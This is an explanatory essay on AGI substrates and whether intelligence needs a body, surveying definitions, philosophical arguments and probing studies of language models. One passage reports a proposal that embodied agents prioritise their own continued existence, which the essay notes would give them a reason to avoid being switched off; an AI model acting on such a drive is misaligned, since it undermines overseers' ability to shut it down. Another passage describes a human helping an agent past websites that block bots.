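# What artificial general intelligence could be made of: machines, living tissue or distributed matter, and what each implies

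## What is meant by a substrate and by a body

Every leading artificial intelligence (AI) system today is a program running on digital silicon chips. AI companies use large fleets of these chips to do research, train models and serve customers, as described in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. If present trends continue, artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system able to do most of the intellectual tasks people can do, would run on the same sort of hardware. Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, calls AGI's architecture and form "more concrete than ever (but not certain)".

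The only known general intelligence is human and runs on living tissue, which is one reason to consider materials other than chips for an artificial one. Bennett (2025), in _What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_, argues that better hardware made the recent growth of language models possible, and that the bottlenecks now are energy and sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner improves per example or trial. Another material might do better on either count. Philosophers also debate substrate independence, the claim that different materials can support the same mental capacities if they keep the right organisation. The choice of material has practical consequences too, because an operator can pause, copy or delete a program, but these operations don't apply as neatly to a dish of living cells or to ten thousand devices scattered over a field.

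Whether AGI needs a body is a separate dispute, and the answer depends partly on what one means by AGI. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) links the success of language models to a revived interest in bodies as a route to human-level cognition.

### Definitions of AGI and their bearing on bodies

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology to mean systems that rival the human brain and that people could use in almost any industrial or military operation calling for human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compare nine definitions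 of AGI and related concepts, and they point out that this one leaves out physical tasks. Gubrud's definition is less clear on this point, because industrial and military operations involve moving things, but planning those movements is a cognitive task.

Companies have since added their own definitions, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists three. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has written that people often see AGI as the point at which an AI matches human performance at all tasks. Google restricts the comparison to most cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Laying bricks and dressing a wound fall under "all tasks" but, on the usual reading, not under "cognitive tasks". Whether OpenAI's definition requires such physical work depends on how one adds up the value of manual labour. Morris and colleagues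 doubted that OpenAI meant to include robotics, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021, but the charter's wording does not settle the question. Press reports cited in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describe an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that ties AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits, a criterion that neither requires a body nor rules one out.

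Surveys of experts often use occupations instead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the common definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Those professions include physical ones such as nursing, cooking and electrical work, but a machine confined to a screen could still meet this definition if enough of the others were office professions.

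Researchers who try to measure AGI have had to specify which physical abilities count. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, in order to measure the mind rather than its actuators or sensors. Its tests still cover sight, hearing, speech, reaction time and the speed of moving a pointer across a screen, so a system without a body would need some channels to the outside to pass. Burnell and colleagues do include motor control in their taxonomy of ten faculties, defined as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators, alongside the ability to operate a computer. They mention touch and smell but don't cover them in detail, because the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour remains unclear.

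Morris and colleagues hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. A rival criterion, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", requires a machine to enter an average American home and make coffee, which takes a robot. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) object that Morris and colleagues never explain why they exclude physical tasks, which seem no harder to specify than mental ones. They regard ranking mental tasks above physical ones as a value judgement that affects which machines get built. Morris and colleagues do observe that robots lag behind software, but the current state of the technology does not justify the definition.

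A program that could do every desk job but could not pick up a cup would count as AGI under Google's definition and that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The same program would fail the coffee test. It would also fall short of "Physical AGI" as defined in *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which requires broad understanding and learning combined with reliable action in the physical world. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) noted that companies and governments were already making important decisions around a term whose meaning AI researchers hotly debate.

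"AGI needs a body" can therefore be a claim about definition or about causes. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, a system that cannot do physical work does not qualify. The causal claim is that a system will never acquire certain intellectual abilities unless it learns them through a body. Only evidence about how systems learn can settle this second claim. Morris and colleagues keep the two separate by leaving physical tasks out of their definition while allowing that embodiment may prove necessary for building the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require.

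### Material, body and location

Discussions of unusual forms of AGI often treat three separate questions as one: what material does the computing, whether the system has a body, and whether it is in one place or many.

A system's substrate is the physical material and organisation that carries out its information processing. The organisation matters as much as the material, since a lump of silicon cannot compute until someone etches circuits into it. Wetware is computing hardware made of living cells or of molecules in solution.

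Embodiment means having a body with sensors and moving parts through which a system interacts with the physical world. The body need not look like a person or an animal. *Physical AI* describes a learned controller that shapes the hot plasma inside a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, by reading the machine's instruments and adjusting its magnets. The controller's physical interface extends over the whole installation. Many researchers also apply the word "embodied" to software agents that move simulated bodies through simulated rooms. Simulated bodies can be useful for research, but they cannot act directly on physical objects.

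Grounding, a term that comes up often in arguments about bodies, is the link between a system's symbols and things outside them. A dictionary has no grounding of its own, because it explains words only with other words and depends on a reader who has seen a glass or a cup. *Physical AI* gives the example of a system that correctly explains how to pick up a glass but cannot judge its weight or notice when it starts to slip. The monograph also warns against concluding that purely digital models have no physical knowledge. They can learn real regularities from text, images and video, but it is an open question how well those regularities support action when conditions change.

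In a closed loop, a system's outputs change its next inputs. When a robot turns its camera, for example, the image it receives changes. Closed loops do not require bodies, since a program that writes code, runs it and reads the error message is also in one.

Bennett's account shows how easily material and body merge. He writes a system's success as

f₃(f₂(f₁))

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware, which turns a program into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, which turns behaviour into success or failure. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result while the program stays the same, so Bennett thinks it pointless to call a program intelligent on the strength of f₁ alone. He calls the habit of doing so "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. In this notation f₂ covers both the chip that does the arithmetic and the limbs that act on the result. For Bennett's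 purpose that is harmless. For choosing what to build it hides a good deal, because an engineer can replace the chip and keep the limbs, or the reverse.

### Four cases

| System | What does the computing | Body | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a data centre | Digital chips | None | Each running copy in one building, the service in many |
| Robot controlled from a remote server | Digital chips | Physical | Body in one place, most of the computing in another |
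| Neurons on a chip playing a simulated game | Living cells joined to a digital computer | Simulated at most | One dish and the equipment around it |
| Swarm of small devices | Usually digital chips | Many small physical ones | Spread out |

The familiar case is a chatbot such as OpenAI's, which has no single location. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI rents its computing capacity from other companies, principally Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026, and that capacity drew an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A single reply, however, normally comes from a group of chips close together.

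A data centre connected to a robot arm is made of the same material as before, but the system now has a body. Keeping the computing apart from the body adds delay. As *Physical AI* explains, a correct estimate that arrives too late may be useless for control, so engineers keep a fast controller on the robot itself. This controller carries out a short queue of commands from the larger model and switches to a fallback behaviour when they expire. Most remotely run robots therefore do some of their computing on board. The separation dates back to at least 1950, when Claude Shannon built Theseus, a maze-solving mechanical mouse whose route was stored in relays under the maze floor.

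A system built from neurons on a chip has a living substrate but almost no body. It has less contact with the physical world than a robot vacuum cleaner. Experimenters grow nerve cells on an electrode array, a chip surface that stimulates the cells electrically and records their activity. An ordinary computer runs a game, turns its state into electrical pulses for the cells, and reads their activity as moves, which change the game and therefore the next pulses.

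Each device in a swarm may contain a chip much like the one in a phone, but the system differs from a phone in that no single device holds all of it. A system's body can be distributed even when its computing is not. *Physical AI* describes traffic management that works through detectors, communication links and signal controllers across a city. One computer in a control room could still make all the decisions. Genewein and colleagues discuss collectives of many AI agents as one path beyond AGI, but such a collective could run inside a single data centre, so having many agents does not necessarily make a system physically distributed.

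### How an artificial neural network computes

Almost all of today's leading systems are artificial neural networks, and researchers who work with cells, molecules or unusual materials often try to reproduce the same few operations. A network consists of simple units. Each unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a rule that usually involves a threshold. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ produces

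y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where b, the bias, shifts the threshold and f is the rule. In the simplest version f gives 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Modern networks mostly use graded rules, for example one that gives zero for any negative total and passes a positive total through unchanged.

A unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both weights set to 1 computes "and" if b is −1.5, because the total rises above zero only when both inputs are on. Changing only b, to −0.5, makes the unit compute "or", because one input is then enough. No choice of weights lets one such unit respond only when exactly one input is on, but three units can do this together. An "or" unit and an "and" unit feed a third, which gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a bias of −0.5. Networks have layers because layers let them compute functions that a single unit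 cannot. The thresholds are also essential, because a stack of layers that only multiplied and added would be equivalent to a single layer.

Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Training begins with more or less random weights, compares the network's output with a desired output, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by one weight. The input is 2, the weight is 0.5 and the desired output is 3. The unit outputs 1, so the squared error is 4. The rate of change is −8, so with η at 0.05 the weight rises to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. Backpropagation finds the rate of change for every weight in the network in one backward pass,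 and training repeats the step over a very large number of examples.

A language model takes in numbers that stand for fragments of text and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment. Most of the computation is still weighted sums. Engineers measure it in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each fragment, a typical model performs roughly two FLOPs per weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition.

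Systems other than digital circuits can also scale and add signals. Electric currents add where wires meet, and several molecules can act together to switch on one gene. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, differ in strength and change with use, which gives living tissue something like adjustable weights. A physical neural network is a device or material whose physical behaviour performs a neural network's operations, so that no processor has to calculate them. However, artificial networks are only loosely inspired by the brain, as Morris and colleagues remark. Besides summing its inputs, a living nerve cell grows, fires in timed pulses, uses up nutrients and eventually dies.

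## The arguments that intelligence needs a body, and the replies

The claim that a thinking machine needs a body is much older than language models. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued this in the 1970s in criticizing programs that followed explicit rules, and roboticists, psychologists and neuroscientists have since argued for other versions. The versions rest on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

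### Dreyfus on skill and background understanding

Dreyfus's *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) is a revised edition of a book that he first published in 1972. His argument about the body goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligent behaviour depends on practical skill and on a sense of what matters in a situation.
2. People owe both to living in a body with needs and abilities, and nobody can write them out in full as facts and rules.
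3. AI programs have only facts and rules to work with.
4. Therefore AI programs will not behave intelligently outside narrow, artificial tasks.

Most adults know how close to stand to a stranger in a lift, but few could state a rule for it. Any rule they came up with would need more rules for crowded lifts, small children and fires, and then rules for deciding which of those applied.

The weak point of Dreyfus's argument today is the claim that programs have only facts and rules. Nobody writes such rules into a neural network, which learns from examples. In 1992 Dreyfus allowed that networks might escape his objection to rules, but he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had human needs and a human-like body. This is a much weaker claim, since a system could generalise differently from people and still do most intellectual tasks well.

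Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, answer a related argument, which they trace to Dreyfus, that the physical world contains more information than symbols can convey. They cite the sampling theorem, which shows that discrete samples can capture a continuous signal without loss if they are taken at twice the signal's highest frequency. Sound up to 20,000 cycles a second needs about 40,000 samples a second. They add that human senses also have limited resolution, and that text, images and sound together carry more information than text alone. These replies address resolution but not skill, since even a perfect recording of a cyclist does not teach the viewer to balance.

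### Brooks and robots without a central plan

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, approached the question from engineering. Robots of the 1970s and 1980s typically used their sensors to build an internal map, planned from it and then carried out the plan. They were slow, and the plan could fail if somebody moved a chair in the meantime. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), Brooks described robots that had no central map or planner.

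One of them, Allen, had three layers of control. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle, so the robot stopped or backed off when something came close. The middle layer made the robot wander by picking a new random direction about every ten seconds. The top layer looked for distant open places and steered towards them. All three ran at once. A higher layer could override some of the signals in a lower one, but the lower layers kept working if it failed.

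Brooks concluded from such machines that researchers should build complete mobile robots and add abilities one layer at a time. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move about and sense their surroundings, and comparatively little time to get from there to language and reasoning. He inferred that moving and sensing are the hard part of intelligence and that the rest is fairly simple once a creature has them. He also argued that a robot in contact with its surroundings has less need of an internal description of them, because it can always look again.

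Brooks rejected AI's traditional schemes of representation and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed partial models of the world. Many critics thought he wanted no internal models at all. Anna Jordanous's historical study, also called *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him calling this criticism invalid.

The layered robots soon reached their limits. Herbert, a robot built in Brooks's laboratory to find and collect drink cans, was very unreliable, and by the late 1990s there was no record of it finishing the job without a fault. Upper layers interfered with the workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour could force engineers to redesign the whole controller.

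The history of language models also casts some doubt on the inference from evolution. Engineers built programs that produce fluent language without limbs or a sense of touch, reversing the order that Brooks recommended. How long evolution took to produce an ability may be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers to reproduce, because they can train a program on what people have already written.

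*Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, accepts for the sake of argument that AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denies that those environments must be physical. Etzioni proposed using operating systems and databases instead, where experiments take less money, effort and expertise. A program in an operating system still has to cope with conditions its designer did not choose. Today's coding agents work in such environments.

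### Harnad and the Chinese dictionary

A robot such as Allen does not need to know what words mean. Harnad (1990) asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself, when their apparent meaning comes from the people who read them. Harnad (2013) later said in *Interview on Symbol Grounding* that a computer applies rules to the shapes of symbols without regard to their meanings.

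His example is a person who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. She looks up a word and finds a string of other words that she doesn't know. She looks those up and finds more. An adult might eventually crack the code with the help of her first language and her experience of the world, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. Somebody with no first language would go round the dictionary for ever. Harnad's argument is that a program which only handles symbols is in this second position:

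1. A program manipulates symbols by their shapes alone.
2. Symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own.
3. Therefore, for its symbols to mean anything, a machine must connect some of them to something that is not a symbol.

Harnad proposed that the senses make this connection in two stages. A system first forms "iconic" representations, analogue copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors. From these it learns "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that separate one kind of thing from another. The system attaches names to these categories and can then combine the names. Once "horse" and "stripes" have a sensory basis, the system can recognise its first zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

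*I, Large Language Model* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, presents Harnad's problem as one that the builders of language models would later have to face. It places the problem in a line of argument that began with the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding a word.

One reply is that Harnad's solution calls for sensors, and a camera bolted to a wall is a sensor, so the argument alone does not show that a machine needs limbs. Another is that a large body of text differs from a dictionary because people wrote it while dealing with the things it describes. Philosophers disagree on whether this difference is enough to ground meaning. Ma and Narayanan say the most commonly accepted view is that text alone cannot do so, but they also cite recent work by Dimitri Coelho Mollo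 and Raphaël Millière, who argue that the internal states of a text-only model can refer to things outside language.

### Every agreed example has a body

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, offers a simpler argument. The only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and evolution links the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to the more advanced behaviour of people. The report therefore hypothesises that a body is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient. It suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind.

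Bakshi (2026) observes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, so researchers have to separate what any such intelligence would require from what human intelligence merely happens to have. If a body is necessary because every agreed example has one, then living cells are necessary too, because every agreed example is made of them. Fellous and colleagues do not conclude this, and their definition of an embodied system even includes simulated ones, so they need a reason why the body is essential and the cells are not.

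Fellous and colleagues base part of their case on a broad definition of intelligence as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a changing environment. Few robots would qualify, because they don't reproduce. Their more useful argument is that an agent that explores its surroundings and gets feedback from them acquires the experience to understand them and to adapt when they change.

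A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, cited in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024), supports a claim of this sort. Held and Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel. One kitten controlled the movement and the other only rode along, so both received the same visual input. The active kitten's vision developed normally and the passive kitten's did not. But both kittens had bodies. The passive one lacked control over what it saw next, so the experiment is better evidence for the need to learn in a closed loop than for the need for a body.

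In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) compare people, animals and chatbots and reach a conclusion similar to Fellous and colleagues'. They think that symphonies and scientific theories required language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, and that chatbots now fall short only in embodiment and, apparently, awareness. But because composers and physicists had all five, the comparison doesn't show which ones they needed.

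### Kadambi and colleagues on the inner body

Akila Kadambi, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and the University of Southern California, and colleagues distinguish external from internal embodiment in an April 2026 paper in the journal *Neuron*. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, external embodiment is a system's ability to perceive its environment, plan actions and respond to feedback from the physical world. Internal embodiment is the continuous monitoring of one's own states, such as tiredness, uncertainty or thirst. Kadambi and colleagues argue that developers concentrate on external embodiment and neglect internal embodiment, although people use internal signals to guide attention, memory, emotion and social behaviour.

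The paper includes a small perceptual test using a point-light display, which represents a moving person by a few dots. Even newborns can recognise such a display as human. The researchers showed an image of one to several leading models. Some failed to identify a person, and one described a constellation of stars. When the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees, even the best models failed. Kadambi and colleagues attribute the difference between people and models to a lifetime of moving about in a human body.

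The result has other possible explanations. People recognise these figures largely from how the dots move, so a still image removes much of what makes the task easy. The models may also have seen few such images in training. Training a model without a body on many point-light figures would help to test these explanations. If it then recognised new figures at any angle, the lack of a body would not have been the obstacle.

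Kadambi and colleagues also claim that inner states would make AI safer. A tired or uncertain person tends to slow down, and a threat to survival discourages recklessness. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, told UCLA Health that a system without internal penalties has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident mistakes or resist manipulation. The researchers propose giving AI lasting internal variables that track uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and influence what the system does. These need not copy human biology. McNulty (2026) writes in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* that such a system should hold back an answer or look for more information when it would otherwise guess. The researchers want new benchmarks to check whether a system can monitor its own states and stay stable when something disturbs them.

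The safety benefit is still a hypothesis. People have all these regulators, and many are overconfident or easily fooled. Some inner drives could even make a system more dangerous. Paolo and colleagues want embodied agents to give priority to their own continued existence, which would give those agents a reason to avoid being switched off. A program on a server can also keep a running estimate of its own uncertainty, so the proposal is an argument for self-monitoring, which does not require a body in the ordinary sense.

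### Ma and Narayanan: grounding without a body

Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan accept that symbols need grounding but deny that grounding requires a body. By embodiment they mean presence in the physical world. They take five established definitions of intelligence and look for a set of properties that would satisfy all of them. They arrive at four:

- **Motivation.** An agent with a goal must rank some states of the world above others. Knowing which symbols tend to follow which does not provide a ranking, so it has to come from outside the symbols, for example from human feedback. A body is not needed. Ma and Narayanan regard survival, the basic goal of animals, as one very difficult goal among many.
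- **Prediction.** This requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from statistical patterns alone.
- **Understanding of causes.** An agent has to act and observe what changes. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it can be digital.
- **Learning from experience.** An agent needs a way to tell good states from bad ones, which again takes grounding, and a method for reaching the good ones. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human by trial and error, without a body.

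If a system without a body can have all four properties, and the four are enough for intelligence, then a body is not necessary. The argument is valid, but chess and Go are small worlds with fixed rules, and success there does not establish that the same method works everywhere. The claim that grounding is necessary needs a further step, because other properties might also be enough for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan reply that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions and that their three other properties all need grounding, so the conclusion depends on whether their list is right.

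As an example, they imagine a language model that runs on a server and works on the internet. It stores its memory in files and writes code to make its own tools. A cooperative human gives it a goal, such as earning a certain sum by a deadline. The agent might sell code fixes, data processing or small software products, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. The human answers its questions, transfers money, completes identity checks and gets it past websites that block bots. The agent must come up with all the ideas, and the human only follows its direct instructions.

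The argument that intelligence can do without a body relies heavily on this human, who has hands and a legal identity and uses ordinary judgement whenever he carries out an instruction. If he counts as part of the system, the system has a body. Otherwise, the agent can still plan and reason, but it depends on someone else for anything that requires a physical person. This dependence need not matter for definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks, since a manager who never lifts a box may still be intelligent, but it does matter for definitions that include physical work.

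The human also supplies some of the agent's grounding, because Ma and Narayanan list communication with him among the things that tie its reasoning to outcomes. The example supports the view that an agent may not need its own body if it can draw on people who have them. A cleaner test would remove the human and leave the agent with only the websites that accept automated customers. The agent might then have trouble receiving payment, but it could still do much of the work Ma and Narayanan describe.

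They also concede that AI "will likely arise *first* from embodiment", because it is hard to build a digital environment that is both rich and consistent. They offer no measurements to support this forecast. They allow that bodily experience may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, but they do not consider such intuition necessary for intelligence. Their disagreement with the supporters of embodiment is therefore mainly about what is possible in principle, and an engineer persuaded by either side would start with a robot.

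### Chalmers on thought without senses

Some philosophers deny that even sensory grounding is necessary. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced a debate on the question for March 2023, with Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning to argue that language models need sensory grounding in order to think and understand, and David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan to argue that they don't. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states the argument he opposes in three lines:

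1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers counts the body's sense of its own position and condition among the senses, so his reply also covers many arguments about bodies. He asks the reader to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had senses or even mental images. It might judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a being seems conceivable, and Chalmers holds that what is conceivable is possible unless something rules it out.

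Several theories might rule out thought without a body or senses, including those that tie concepts to sensory experience or thought to bodily movement. Each has a modest form, which applies to some thought, and a strong form, which applies to all thought. Chalmers argues that the evidence favours the modest forms, which allow for a being that thinks about numbers without ever having seen anything.

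A pure thinker could not fully grasp what red is, what walking or dancing is like, or how to ride a bicycle. Without language, it also could not think about Barack Obama as a particular man, because nothing would connect it to him. But the name "Obama" in a text has a causal history that leads back through other speakers to the man, so a system that learned the name from text could think about him. This answers Harnad directly, since the community of speakers, most of whom have bodies, links the word to the thing.

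Chalmers calls his quick arguments far from conclusive, and he does not claim that language models think. He also thinks a human born without any senses would very likely never develop thought. His arguments concern what could exist and give little guidance on how to build it or how much data the training would take. He reports one comparison between real systems, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The text-only version did about as well on standardised exams, including law school exams, as the version that also processed images, though such exams hardly require sight.

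### A simulated body as a compromise

On a middle view, AI needs a body, but a simulated one is enough. Ma and Narayanan find this view in LeCun's 2022 plan for machines that build their own models of the world, and in a 2020 paper by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who argued that understanding language requires experience through several senses but that this experience can be virtual. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, found little or no mention of embodiment as a requirement in LeCun's plan, so whether he holds this view is open to dispute.

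A simulated robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking anything, and developers can run many copies at once. Paolo and colleagues expect simulators to take over much of the role that collected datasets now play in training. But a simulator contains only the physics its designers put in or that a model has learned from data, so a system trained with inaccurate friction will learn that inaccuracy.

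If a simulated body is enough, the entire system can run in a data centre, and the supposed need for a body is no obstacle to AGI on digital chips. This position is close to Ma and Narayanan's. It remains disputed whether the environment has to resemble physical space or whether files, websites and programs are enough. Paolo and colleagues define "embodied" broadly enough to include a router that senses network traffic and adapts to it. By that standard, Etzioni's software agents also have bodies, and the two sides disagree about little except the meaning of the word.

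### Being intelligent, becoming intelligent and proving it

Tan and Jaiswal's argument, unlike those above, is about proof. There is no agreed test for AGI, so in practice a system will count as AGI when enough leading researchers are convinced. Superhuman chess and good exam results have not convinced them. Language models still did poorly on written tests of common sense in 2023, and Tan and Jaiswal expected success on those tests to persuade some people but not settle the matter. They conclude that the most persuasive demonstration would be a robot that learns and performs a wide range of everyday tasks over a long period, in places that nobody has prepared for it. Researchers at Brown University, in *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), likewise reject Alan Turing's idea that text conversation is a sufficient test of intelligence.

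A robot that passed would be impressive, but the argument infers what matters from what persuades people, and these can differ. A program that did most office jobs well for several years would probably persuade many employers without moving anything. Developers could also train a system without a body and give it one for the exam. Passing would then prove that the system could control a body, but not whether it had needed one to learn.

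Tan and Jaiswal also argue that AGI requires a body, partly because people most often imagine using it as a general-purpose robot. This is an argument about how to define AGI, and Fellous and colleagues' argument similarly uses a broad definition of intelligence. Harnad and Chalmers disagree about what meaning and thought consist of, which is also a question about the nature of intelligence, and experiments on robots are unlikely to resolve it.

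The arguments drawn from Brooks, the kitten experiment and the later Dreyfus concern learning, as does most of what Kadambi and colleagues say about perception. Tan and Jaiswal also make a point about learning, because they think a description in words leaves out too much. A text can state that a banana is ripe when it has a certain colour, but people know this because somebody ate bananas of that colour and came to no harm. It is an open question whether a machine has to repeat such experience or can learn enough from other people's records of it. Researchers can investigate this by training systems without bodies and testing what they know about physical objects.

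## What systems trained without a body have learned about the physical world

If a language model trained only on text has learned anything about colours or streets, it learned it from what people wrote. Questions alone are a poor test of what it has learned, because a correct answer may repeat a sentence from the training data. Researchers therefore also look for information about the physical world in the numbers the network computes while producing its answer.

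### Maps and dates inside a language model

When a language model processes the name "Lima", each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers. To find out whether the list contains the city's location, a researcher records it for thousands of place names and fits a formula:

latitude ≈ a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ + c

Here h₁ to hₙ are the model's internal numbers, and the researcher chooses a₁ to aₙ and c to keep the formula's error small for places whose latitude is known. A second formula does the same for longitude. The language model does not change. The researcher then tests the formulas, which are called linear probes, on places not used to fit them. The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average every time.

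Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, applied this method to Meta's Llama-2 language models, using the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures. On the largest model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for location and 0.84 for year of death, but only 0.36 for the location of landmarks in New York City. Non-linear probes did only slightly better, which suggests that the model stores the information in a simple form.

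Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that the model might register only which country a place is in, and the probe could then supply each country's coordinates, producing a map that the model itself lacked. They checked this by training the probe without one country at a time, then testing it on that country. The errors more than doubled but stayed well below chance level. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong spot, which they took as weak evidence that the model represents space itself.

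A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark held one unit of a small Llama-2 model at different fixed values while it completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book appeared, and the decade it predicted changed. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that making a model's internal representations of locations less accurate also made its answers less accurate. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) finds that such interventions also change answers to spatial puzzles, but that the underlying representations are fragmented and only weakly connected to the model's decisions.

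The most serious challenge comes from *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), which repeated the analysis with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, so no network processes the name. Averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location on the same places, compared with about 0.9 for a small Llama-2 model. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from sorting places into the right country, and it ordered places within countries poorly. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which separate places that share a name, reached 0.79. Llama-2 beat these mainly on precision, with a median error of about 760 km, compared with about 2,450 km for the article vectors. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average.

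Word vectors can do this because people write differently about different places. Names of eastern places sat closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and names of southern ones closer to "dengue". Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain the same effect mathematically in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them, and the researchers prove that this regularity makes a word-vector model arrange the months in a circle. The circle remained even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

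Barenholtz argues only that a successful probe cannot establish that a language model has an internal model of the world, not that it lacks one. This matters less to the dispute about bodies than it might seem, because if simple statistics about neighbouring words contain a rough world map, then text contains a lot of physical information, whatever form the network stores it in. But geography is an easy test, since people also learn where Lima is from books and maps. Smells and movements are a harder one.

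### How people and models rate the same words

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues ran such a test on about 4,400 English words. They took the human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on general qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine the thing is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each thing through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso.

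The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had been trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images. Each model rated the words four times. The models' first replies were that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked instead how much "human beings" experience each thing.

A rank correlation between GPT-4's ratings of words and people's ratings is 1 when both put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-4's correlation with the human average was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The decline was not perfectly regular, since the correlation was only 0.64 for how exciting a word is.

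People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with an individual person less than two people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for bodily actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six in the last two groups.

The researchers also tested whether the models relate words to one another as people do. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but people consider pasta much more like noodles than like roses. The researchers treated each word's ratings as a position in space, measured the distances between all the words, and compared the models' distances with people's. For OpenAI's models, the match was only slightly worse for the senses than for the general qualities, but far worse for bodily actions. For Google's models, it was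 about equally poor for the senses and for actions.

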